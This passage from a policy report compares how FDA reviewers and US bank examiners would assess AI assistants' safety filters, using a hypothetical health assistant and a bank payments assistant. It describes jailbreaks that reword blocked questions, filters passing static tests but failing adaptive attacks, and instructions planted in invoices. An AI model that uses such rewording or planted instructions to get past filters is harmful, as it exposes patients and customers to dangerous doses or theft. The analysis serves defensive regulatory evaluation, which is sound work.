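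The draft asks makers to explain where their training and test data came from, how people labelled them, and whether they represent the intended patients. The test data should be independent of the training data. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that makers should also validate an algorithm in the population that will use it. For Case B, this means testing with real patients' wording, including spelling mistakes and limited English, and not only with questions that engineers invented.

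The draft recommends that makers fix their performance test plan in advance and report results for relevant subgroups, along with the statistical uncertainty. It also covers usability, because users can misread accurate output. Under the draft, makers should also describe how they will detect a decline in performance after launch, correct it and tell users.

The security part of the draft comes closest to addressing adversarial robustness. It lists threats such as poisoned training data, model theft and evasion, in which someone deliberately crafts or alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. A safety filter is a classifier, so a jailbreak that gets past it fits this description well. The draft also connects these threats to security testing, for which the FDA has separate expectations, including penetration testing.

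A maker could follow the draft and still fail to test for someone like the mother in Case B. The security part covers bad actors and usability testing covers people who misunderstand a product, but she is neither. If a company has separate security and usability teams, neither might consider her its responsibility. A maker could also test the main model against evasion but forget the filter, because the filter makes no medical judgement. The draft also doesn't set an attack budget or a pass mark, so a reviewer and a maker would have to agree on what counts as enough.

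### When the filter or the model changes

A maker that changes a cleared device must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the maker usually needs a new submission. Otherwise, the maker records its reasoning and makes the change. The submission requirement is awkward for filters because attackers find new methods faster than a company can prepare a submission.

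A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update a device without a new submission each time. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan contains a description of the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Makers can use a plan on all three routes to market. Some modifications still trigger a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

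The guidance does not discuss safety filters as a separate case. The table shows how its approach would probably apply to Case B.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the filter on newly found attacks | Probably, if the plan fixes the training method, tests and pass marks |
| Adjusting the filter to block fewer legitimate questions | Probably, within stated limits |
| A vendor's automatic update to the filter | Only if the maker can test the new version before patients use it |
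| Replacing the underlying language model | Uncertain, and harder if the new model behaves very differently |
| Allowing the assistant to recommend doses | Almost certainly not, because the intended use changes |

The maker of the retrained filter might state in its plan that it will retrain the filter every month and release the new version only if testers with a fixed number of attempts succeed no more often than before, the filter blocks at most 2% of real symptom questions, and it misses no more emergencies than the authorised version. The second condition matters because retraining on attacks can make a filter block more honest questions. If a new version fails any condition, the old one stays in use.

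The FDA reviews this method once and does not approve each monthly result, so a plan with an easy attack test would let the maker release weak filters for years with the agency's authorisation. Reviewers would need to examine the plan's attack test even more carefully than the first set of results.

Replacing the main model can weaken a device's protection even if the filter stays the same, because the old model may have refused many requests that the filter missed, and the new one may comply. The device maker may not control when the model changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how makers can detect and respond to updates by outside model developers, for instance through contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version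 and to receive notice of changes. The same terms would make sense for a rented filter, since AWS updates its filter models automatically.

### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024. According to a summary by the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the FDA suggested in its briefing for that meeting that existing quantitative tests might not be enough to ensure safe use, and that makers should consider whether generative AI raises a product's risk class. The committee discussed mental health in November 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that experts wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, and a distinction between products sold directly to consumers and those a clinician prescribes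 and oversees. Some also worried about people who use unregulated chatbots for mental health support.

The August 2026 discussion paper goes much further, proposing to rate each function by how strongly it directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A patient-facing function may rate higher than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A disclaimer would not help much. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* warns companies that the FDA might consider an output "action-directing" even if they market the product as purely informational.

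The FDA would assess the finished product, which includes its guardrails, prompts and document look-up, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Good scores for the underlying model would therefore not be enough. Testing would begin with benchmarks covering up to ten elements. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", is close to what a safety filter does. Testers would try adversarial prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift away from the permitted subject. Refusing too much would also count as a failure. Clinical confirmation would follow the benchmarks, and might mean running the assistant silently alongside normal care or having trained actors play patients.

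This is the closest the FDA has come to asking for robustness evidence, and it would give a reviewer a good reason to ask about Case B's reworded question. But the paper defines benchmarking as the use of well-defined, reusable tests and datasets, which sounds like static testing. In Young's study, filters did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, so a reusable test could make a weak filter look strong. The FDA asks whether outside bodies might keep test sets secret. Secrecy would stop makers from training on the questions, but the questions still would not change in response to the filter's answers.

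Adaptive testing could easily fit the proposed rules. The FDA wants makers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and a maker can specify the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the definition of success without specifying the prompts. The agency also wants judges to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even when the judge is another language model. Feier and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark GPT-5's own answers, which would not meet that standard.

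#### Trading early evidence for monitoring

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it helps companies get AI products through the FDA, but its argument has some force for filters, which constantly face new attacks. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will make this change because, in Lenz's experience, it has been reluctant to follow through on similar offers for other devices.

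How well monitoring works depends on which conversations people review. Suppose Case B has 100,000 conversations a month, and in 50 of them a reworded question gets an answer with a dangerous dose. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations would have only a 22% chance of seeing even one of these failures. Suppose instead that they drew the 500 at random from conversations in which the filter blocked a question and then let a similar one through. If there were 2,000 of these, including all 50 failures, the sample would contain 12 or 13 failures on average. The FDA's proposal for periodic clinician review of samples could therefore catch this weak filter or miss it for months, depending on how the maker chooses the samples.

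Limbic's Unpacked, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent, already relies on this kind of trade. Limbic takes part in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. According to Innolitics, Unpacked checks each patient's message before the language model sees it and each draft answer before the patient hears it, and it sends safety alerts to a supervising clinician. Case B may lack that last safeguard late at night, when a parent is alone with the assistant.

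The August proposals are not binding. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not draft guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington thought in August that formal policy might take months or years. In its October priority list, the FDA aims to write a draft by September 2027, so a draft is now more likely to come at the shorter end of that range.

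### Who checks a hospital's own assistant?

The FDA regulates device makers, but it does not license hospitals or supervise how doctors practise. A hospital that buys an authorised assistant has some duties, such as reporting deaths that the device may have caused, but the FDA does not inspect how well the hospital chose it or set it up. This leaves a gap if the hospital can edit the assistant's instructions or weaken its filter, because the maker's evidence covers the product only as the maker configured it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) covers the agency's request for views on postmarket monitoring, including the open question of how makers, clinicians and hospitals should share the work.

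Many hospital assistants will have no outside device maker, because a hospital can rent a general language model and a cloud filter, write its own instructions and put the result on its website. If the assistant is not a device, usually only the hospital checks it before launch. Privacy law protects the patient records behind it, the Federal Trade Commission can act against some deceptive claims, and an injured patient can sue, but none of these requires a regulator to check the filter before patients use it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025.

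Hospitals' own checks probably vary a lot in quality. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who must make sure the tools keep working. Small rural hospitals are unlikely to have staff who can test a filter by attacking it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his view that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. This framework would not help small rural hospitals, because it would cover only academic centres.

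### Case B as a device

Suppose the maker says Case B helps patients and parents understand symptoms and decide where to seek care. That is a medical purpose, and the maker applies through the De Novo route.

The risk file offers the best chance of catching the weak filter. The maker will certainly list a toxic dose as a hazard and the filter as a control. If someone adds "user rewords a blocked question" as a cause, the maker has to test for it and will probably find the problem within a day. If the file lists only "user asks for a dose", the maker runs its 500 fixed questions, and the filter blocks them all and passes verification.

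Validation might catch the problem by luck if an actor playing a worried parent keeps pressing after the first refusal, but not if the script ends there.

The application then goes to an FDA reviewer, who mostly studies the maker's documents and does not normally attack the product. A reviewer who knows language models would notice that each question appears only once and could put the review on hold until the maker supplies more evidence. The evasion threat in the 2025 draft and the scope tests in the 2026 paper both support asking for that evidence, but neither document requires a particular test, so the decision to ask depends on the reviewer.

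After launch, the maker has to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. This could expose the weak filter, but only after someone is hurt, and only if a doctor who treats a poisoned child learns where the dose came from. Careful review of the assistant's logs could reveal the weakness sooner.

### Case B as a wellness product

Now suppose the maker keeps the same software but markets Case B as a companion that helps families "learn about their health and live well", with a notice that it gives no medical advice. The maker's lawyers conclude that it is a wellness product. They may be wrong, because it still answers questions about symptoms, but the maker does not need the FDA's agreement before launch.

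From that point, none of the later steps apply. The maker has no legal duty to the FDA to keep a risk file, verify the filter or validate the assistant with parents. No reviewer sees the test results, and the maker can replace the filter or the model at any time without a change control plan. A responsible company might do all this work anyway, but a careless one could launch with an untested filter, and the FDA would most likely hear about the toxic dose from a journalist, a researcher or the child's family.

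The FDA could then decide that the product was a device all along and demand that the maker stop selling it or apply for authorisation. The maker might reply that it designed the assistant to refuse dosing questions, so its intended use was never medical. That defence depends on the filter to keep the assistant's answers within the wellness category, but because the maker claimed that category, nobody outside the company checked whether the filter worked.

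## How do US bank supervisors check models now that SR 11-7 is gone?

A US bank does not need a regulator's approval to launch an assistant like the one in Case A. Bank examiners review the assistant later, if at all, and mostly assess how well the bank has checked it. Until 17 April 2026, they judged this against SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The agencies then replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI. Examiners still ask about AI, and the OCC has since given its examiners a guide to it, but neither SR 26-2 nor the guide requires a bank to attack its filter and report the result.

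### What SR 11-7 covered

Model risk management is how a bank develops, validates, monitors and governs the models it relies on. Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula that predicts which borrowers will default.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text of SR 11-7 in 2017 with technical changes. Its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attributes model risk mainly to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. A bank that relied on a general-purpose filter to catch bad investment advice could be misusing a model in this sense, even if the filter caught threats and insults well.

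Developers were supposed to start with a clear statement of purpose, show that their data suited that purpose, and test the model over a range of inputs to find where it performed poorly. People with no stake in the result then validated the model. The same standard applied to models banks bought.

Validation had three parts. One was conceptual soundness, where reviewers asked whether the design and data suited the intended use. For a trained classifier in Case A, they would ask whether its training examples resemble what the bank's customers write.

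In ongoing monitoring, which began at launch, banks looked for changes in customers, products or markets that made the model less reliable. As part of this, they studied overrides, where staff reverse or ignore the model's output. If bank agents released 30% of the messages that a filter had blocked, the filter would probably need revision. Banks also benchmarked models, which means comparing a model's results with those of an alternative. A bank could benchmark a filter by running a second one silently on the same traffic and having staff read the conversations on which the two disagreed.

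Outcomes analysis compared a model's estimates with what actually happened. The FDIC's example is value at risk, an estimate of how much a trading desk could lose on a bad day. If the model predicts that losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days, the bank should see two or three such losses in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would suggest that the model understates the risk. This check is much harder for a filter, because a bad loan eventually shows up in the accounts, while a missed jailbreak goes unnoticed until somebody reads the conversation or a customer complains.

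#### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. An organisation can easily hold reviews that only appear to meet this standard. In Case A, a reviewer who reports to the manager launching the assistant has little reason to delay it, and an independent reviewer who has spent twenty years on credit models may not know what a jailbreak is. The FDIC's text also suggests that a record of models the bank changed because of validation is a practical sign of influence.

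If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it had fixed them. If the bank could not fully validate a new model before launch, for instance because it had too little data, it had to record this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and rely on other controls in the meantime. After launch, the bank reviewed each model at least once a year.

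All of this depended on governance. The board and senior managers set the policy, and the bank kept a model inventory detailed enough for an outsider to see what each model did and whether anyone had validated it.

### What the stress and sensitivity tests were meant to find

Sensitivity analysis shows whether a small change in a model's inputs causes an unexpectedly large change in its output. Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's chance of default at 3%, and raising the applicant's income from $60,000 to $60,500 moves the estimate to 9%. A $500 difference in income doesn't justify that jump, so the model is probably unstable. Validators also changed several inputs at once, because changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together.

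Stress testing runs a model on extreme inputs to find where it stops working. A mortgage model built in good years might produce sensible estimates with unemployment at 5% and absurd ones at 15%. The bank could then rebuild the model, limit its use or rely on it less.

Both tests make sense for a filter. A filter that blocks a request for a stranger's account balance but passes the same request with "please" in front is unstable in much the same way as the credit model. In Young's study, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy depended heavily on the template around each prompt, so it in effect failed a sensitivity test.

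But testers can vary text in far more ways than a loan application. If each word in a 20-word message has five plausible substitutes, there are 100 ways to change one word, 4,750 ways to change two, and more than three quadrillion versions in all. Validators can test a sample of these, which may well show that a filter is fragile. The sample is less likely to contain the particular wording that an attacker would find by watching how the assistant responds. SR 11-7's tests were designed with markets and borrowers in mind, rather than attackers searching for a model's weak spots.

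### How examiners used the guidance

At a large bank, an examiner would typically ask for the model inventory, choose some models whose failure would be costly, and read their validation reports. The examiner would then check whether the bank had fixed the problems its own validators had found. Examiners did not normally rebuild or attack the models. If the bank's work was poor, the examiner could raise a formal finding that management had to address.

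The OCC gave its examiners a booklet on model risk in the *Comptroller's Handbook*. Some people seem to have read the guidance more strictly than the agency intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

This kind of examination works only for models in the bank's inventory. If a bank had treated its filter as ordinary software and left it out, there would have been no validation report to read, and an examiner might not have known the filter existed.

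### What changed on 17 April 2026

SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve publishes under the old title *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps much of SR 11-7's structure, including effective challenge, the three parts of validation, the model inventory and the principle that banks should validate models they buy. It is shorter, though, and looser on several points that matter for filters.

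| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques | "Complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Fixed rules | No explicit exclusion | Excluded if no such theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
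| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the FDIC's version mostly spared banks under $1 billion | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Harm in view | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Stress and sensitivity tests | Recommended where appropriate | Not mentioned |

SR 26-2's narrower idea of harm could matter in Case A. If a customer tricks the assistant into insulting the bank's own products and posts the screenshot, the bank has suffered reputational damage, which SR 11-7 listed among the results of model risk. Under SR 26-2, the incident would count as harm only if someone showed that it cost the bank money.

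SR 26-2's omission of stress and sensitivity tests probably matters less than it seems. The guidance still tells banks to match testing to a model's complexity and importance, and validators who have always run these tests are unlikely to stop. But a new team working only from the 2026 text would find tests on fresh data and later periods, comparisons with other methods and checks on data quality, and nothing that would prompt it to look for inputs that break the model.

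The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew several other documents, including the handbook booklet and a 2021 interagency statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. Those systems are probably the closest thing in ordinary banking to a safety filter, because the people they look for change their behaviour to avoid detection.

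#### The gap left by generative AI

The agencies explain the exclusion in a footnote, where they call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI means systems that take actions, as Case A does when it sets up a payment. In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

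The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative AI remains subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* focuses more on what bankers now have to work out for themselves. These views are compatible, because a bank that launches Case A still has to manage the risk but can no longer look up what its supervisors would consider a reasonable validation.

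Many banks will probably keep using the old methods voluntarily. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* calls the core principles of model risk management a good starting point for generative AI. Large banks already employ validators and keep model inventories, so adding an AI assistant to the inventory would be easier than inventing a separate process. The risk of lawsuits also gives banks a reason to be careful. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, though presumably from a small base.

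### Does a safety filter still count as a model?

SR 26-2 does not mention safety filters. The answers in this table are interpretations of its text, and an examiner or a bank's lawyer might read it differently.

| Part of Case A's protection | Under SR 11-7 | Under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | Probably not a model | Not a model |
| Fixed limit on payments | Probably not a model | Not a model |
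| Trained classifier that gives a risk score | A model | Probably a model |
| Small language model trained to write "safe" or "unsafe" | Arguable | Probably excluded as generative AI |
| General language model acting as judge | Arguable | Excluded as generative AI |
| Cloud filter whose design the vendor keeps secret | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

The word list and the payment limit are deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them, which SR 26-2 explicitly excludes. They were probably outside SR 11-7 too, because they do not produce estimates, but a footnote in that guidance said that qualitative methods outside its scope still needed a rigorous control process.

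A trained classifier fits the new definition fairly well. It has learned by statistical methods to turn a message into a number, such as a 0.83 probability that the message breaks the policy. SR 26-2 also says that its principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

A bank could still argue that the classifier is only a component of a generative system, and that the whole system is out of scope. Or it might accept that the classifier is a model but call it immaterial. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on a model's purpose and exposure. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the portfolio a model affects, but a filter has no portfolio. If the bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. This second argument would be weak for a filter that guards payments, but plausible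 for one that only screens questions about opening hours and fees.

Many modern filters are harder to classify because they are language models themselves. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, takes a conversation as input and generates a verdict as text. In Young's tests, two such filters sometimes answered the prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of judging it. On a literal reading, a filter that generates text is generative AI, even if it should only ever generate one word. But the bank's software can instead use the probability that the model assigns to that word, which looks much more like a quantitative estimate. Two banks could therefore install the same filter, configure it differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether SR 26-2 applies to it.

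Granite Guardian, WildGuard and GPT-4o used as a judge did best on the financial test by Kang and colleagues, and all three are language models. A bank that chooses its filter for accuracy may well choose one that SR 26-2 doesn't cover.

Validating only one layer of a filter can also hide failures in another. Suppose that Case A's classifier stops 7,000 of the month's 10,000 attacks, and a language model behind it stops another 2,500, so that 500 succeed. A validator who followed SR 26-2 strictly would examine only the classifier. The report would be accurate about the 7,000, but it would be the same if the language model missed 2,000 attacks instead of 500. The sensible remedy is to validate the whole assistant as one system, which SR 26-2 allows but doesn't call for.

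A bank that rents a cloud filter may not know whether SR 26-2 covers the filter. The guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises banks to understand a vendor's model and monitor its results. If the vendor replaces a classifier with a language model in an automatic update, the filter could fall outside the guidance without the bank noticing.

### What examiners have asked since

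In June 2026, three sources told The Daily Record (2026) that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. Examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, client data, human oversight, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that shut a system down.

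The sources also mentioned guardrails, but as part of a bank's governance framework, where the word may mean controls of any kind. The report is therefore weak evidence that examiners were asking about safety filters in particular. The areas they singled out also differ from Case A, since a bank might have answered every question about lending and sanctions without mentioning its customer assistant.

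Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have usable tools even though recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. The June questions partly support this. An examiner can ask to see almost anything that bears on a bank's safety, but judging the answer is harder without a shared standard for good evidence, and two examiners could easily accept different things.

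#### The Treasury-backed framework

Some help had come from outside the supervisory agencies. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury backed, appeared in February 2026. It belongs to a set of guides for banks that also includes an AI Lexicon. According to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, the work involved the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a public-private partnership that the Treasury formed.

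The lexicon is meant to keep executives, compliance staff and engineers from misunderstanding one another, and Independent Banker reports that it is also meant for bank examiners. This aim is modest but useful for filters, because "guardrail" can mean a piece of software to an engineer and a board policy to an examiner. A bank that has only reviewed a policy could truthfully tell the examiner that it has tested its guardrails. Banks can choose whether to use the framework.

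#### The states' examination playbook

In September 2026 the state supervisors went further when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook with questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

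That figure is based on the number of banks, not their assets. Many of the largest US banks have national charters and answer mainly to the OCC, while most state-chartered banks are small. The playbook is more useful for that reason, because most of those small banks are well below the $30 billion level at which SR 26-2 is meant to become relevant. They also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so a state examiner may ask the playbook's questions at a bank whose federal examiner has no equivalent list.

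PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the playbook covers generative AI. By mid-November, states were moving AI oversight into routine supervision and setting clearer expectations for how banks and other financial companies document their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Examiners requesting documents may be the first people to ask a small bank that rents an AI assistant from a vendor whether the assistant's safety filter has a test report.

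### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The most detailed federal document is the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, published on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean the technologies that US law has called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The term includes Case A's assistant and doesn't require a system to be more intelligent than a person. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of SI tools and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

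The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the principles in SR 26-2 already cover others. It therefore addresses much of what SR 26-2 left out.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework is a resource for examiners. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and they are not expected to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. They should tailor their work to the importance of each use and, for community banks, to the size and complexity of the bank.

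The wording of the components is just as cautious, and most of the verbs are "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them one by one. Those that bear most directly on a safety filter are these:

| Component | Substance, in Morrison Foerster's summary | What it could mean in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, and which data and actions it can reach | A written list of forbidden results, which a tester could try to produce |
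| Model risk management | Certain principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems that vary in their answers or that vendors keep updating | Validation of the filter, repeated when the vendor changes it |
| Cybersecurity | The breadth of an agent's permissions and tools may count as part of the attack surface | More scrutiny of the payments tool than of answers about fees |
| Performance monitoring | Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm | A search for successful attacks, and not only a monthly accuracy score |
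| Testing | Range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how material the use is | Stronger tests where the assistant can move money |

The cybersecurity component comes closest to considering an adversary. An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get into a system or influence it. Counting the assistant's tools as part of that surface lets an examiner treat a planted instruction in an invoice as a security problem and bring in colleagues who know about intrusions. Under SR 11-7, the filter would more naturally have gone to people who validate credit models.

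The point about rare events is also useful, because 500 successful attacks among 2 million conversations would barely change an average. An examiner who has read this component has a reason to ask how the bank would notice such attacks.

The framework also improves on the boundary that SR 26-2 drew. The OCC tells examiners that risk classification may depend on consequences, human oversight and how much authority the bank has delegated, rather than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a basic word list that is meant to keep thieves from using the payments tool deserves close attention, even though it is not a model.

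However, an examiner cannot cite the framework to require a bank to run an adaptive test. The framework contains no enforceable standards, and its testing component makes the amount and independence of testing depend on materiality. Morrison Foerster sensibly advises treating the framework as a sign of what OCC examiners may consider. A well-run bank will probably prepare answers accordingly, but a bank that prefers to do the minimum can point to the disclaimer.

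### Has the promised request for information appeared?

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Agencies often begin work on new guidance with such a request, so that banks, vendors and researchers can submit evidence before drafting starts.

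The OCC repeated the plan in its spring report on risks to banks. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarised the report in May and noted that answers to the request might shape future supervisory expectations. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since. The OCC's November framework covers some of the same topics, but it came from one agency, and examiners at banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC may use something else or nothing.

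### Case A in an examination

Suppose Case A's bank has a national charter and $80 billion in assets, which puts it under the OCC and well above the SR 26-2 threshold. Its filter consists of a word list, a trained classifier and a language model that judges doubtful messages. An examiner arrives a few weeks after the November framework came out.

The examiner asks for the model inventory and finds the classifier in it. Its validation report is competent. The bank's validators tested the classifier on 5,000 of last year's conversations, checked the training data and measured the wrongful block rate. Because only about 0.5% of conversations involve an attack, the sample contained roughly 25 attacks, and the classifier caught 20. The validators reported an 80% detection rate but did not mention that, with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to more than 90%.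 The bank had not yet installed the classifier when these conversations took place, so none of the attackers had adapted to it.

The language model used as a judge is missing from the inventory because the bank's lawyers read SR 26-2 as excluding it. The bank keeps a separate list of AI tools, which includes the judge's owner and vendor but no tests. Under SR 11-7, the examiner could have argued that the judge was a model and asked why nobody had validated it, but the footnote in SR 26-2 now rules out that argument.

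So the examiner turns to the new framework and asks instead what a thief with a customer's login could make the payments assistant do, and how the bank knows. A good answer would begin with the fixed limits on the amount and destination of payments, then describe what happened when somebody tried to get past the filter. If the bank has only the vendor's score on a public test, the examiner can say that this seems like too little evidence for a system that moves money and ask what the bank plans to do about it.

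The bank may well agree to run an attack test, since few banks want a dispute with their examiner. If it refuses, evidence that the assistant leaks account details would give the examiner a strong case, because banks already have legal duties to protect customer data. The case would be much weaker if the bank had only failed to test. The examiner would then have to show that launching a payments assistant without an attack test was an unsafe practice in itself, and neither SR 26-2 nor the November framework sets a standard for judging that.

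## What do the two systems share, and what do both miss?

FDA reviewers and bank examiners both mostly read evidence that a company has produced about its own product and judge whether that evidence is good enough. Neither normally attacks the product to test it. They differ in what they oversee, when they see the evidence and what they can do about it.

| | FDA | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
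| What the regulator oversees | A product with a stated medical use | An institution, including the tools it uses |
| When it sees evidence | Before sale, if the device needs authorisation | During examinations, usually after launch |
| Who holds the evidence | The maker, with the application on file at the FDA | The bank, which shows it to examiners on request |
| Legal force | Statutes and regulations bind makers; guidance does not | Banking law binds banks; SR 26-2 and the OCC framework do not |
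| How it handles changes | New submission for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | The bank decides whether to validate again |
| Who reviews independently | FDA staff | The bank's own validators, whose work examiners check |
| What happens after a failure | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; the FDA can seek a correction or recall | The bank reports serious security incidents; examiners can raise findings or take enforcement action |

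The difference in legal force used to be smaller in practice. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The agencies have ruled out criticising a bank merely for not following SR 26-2.

Who holds the report matters more for an attack test than for most documents, because a good report lists attacks that work. If the bank keeps it, there are fewer copies to protect. Regulators' systems can leak too. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) reports that regulators have said they will tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own data within 72 hours, but only in a memo that nobody can enforce.

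### What each does better

The FDA ties evidence to a product's stated use. If Case B's maker claims that the assistant helps parents decide where to seek care, the maker has to show that it does. The FDA's 2025 draft also recommends an advance test plan and independent test data, which make it harder for a maker to keep adjusting the product or the test until the product passes.

Bank supervision is less strict about timing. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), banks generally validate a model before first using it. But a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validating it, provided the bank considers the model's limitations and puts suitable controls in place.

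Bank supervisors oversee the deployer, which writes the assistant's instructions, sets the filter's threshold and decides which tools the assistant can use. In health care, the deployer may be a hospital, which the FDA does not supervise. A bank examiner can also return a year later and ask which attacks have succeeded since the last visit.

The FDA could do more of this for Case B than for most devices. It generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for a device that enters the market through 510(k). For a De Novo request, which is Case B's likely route, the draft allows the FDA to make such a plan a special control, which would require the maker to monitor the assistant after launch.

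### Expected conditions and chosen ones

Both systems judge a product mainly on a sample of the conditions expected in normal use, such as representative patients at the FDA and fresh or later data under SR 26-2. These samples measure ordinary error well, but they can miss failures that an attacker finds by choosing messages deliberately.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a forbidden answer out of Case A. Validators who try 500 random wordings have a 95% chance of finding none that work, and they would be right to report that the filter rarely fails. An attacker whose program tries 20,000 has an 86% chance of finding at least one, unless the bank locks the account first. The attacker can then reuse that wording or post it online, so a wording that validators would rarely sample might account for most of next month's attacks.

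Regulators could fairly reply that they already ask about more than normal use. In the draft, the FDA recommends testing a model's robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, where the risk justifies it. It names evasion as a threat and asks for penetration testing and fuzz testing "at minimum". This part of the draft is meant to help makers of "cyber devices" meet their obligations under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Case B would very probably be a cyber device because it runs over the internet. For banks, SR 11-7 recommended stress tests, and the OCC (2026) now tells examiners that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" grow.

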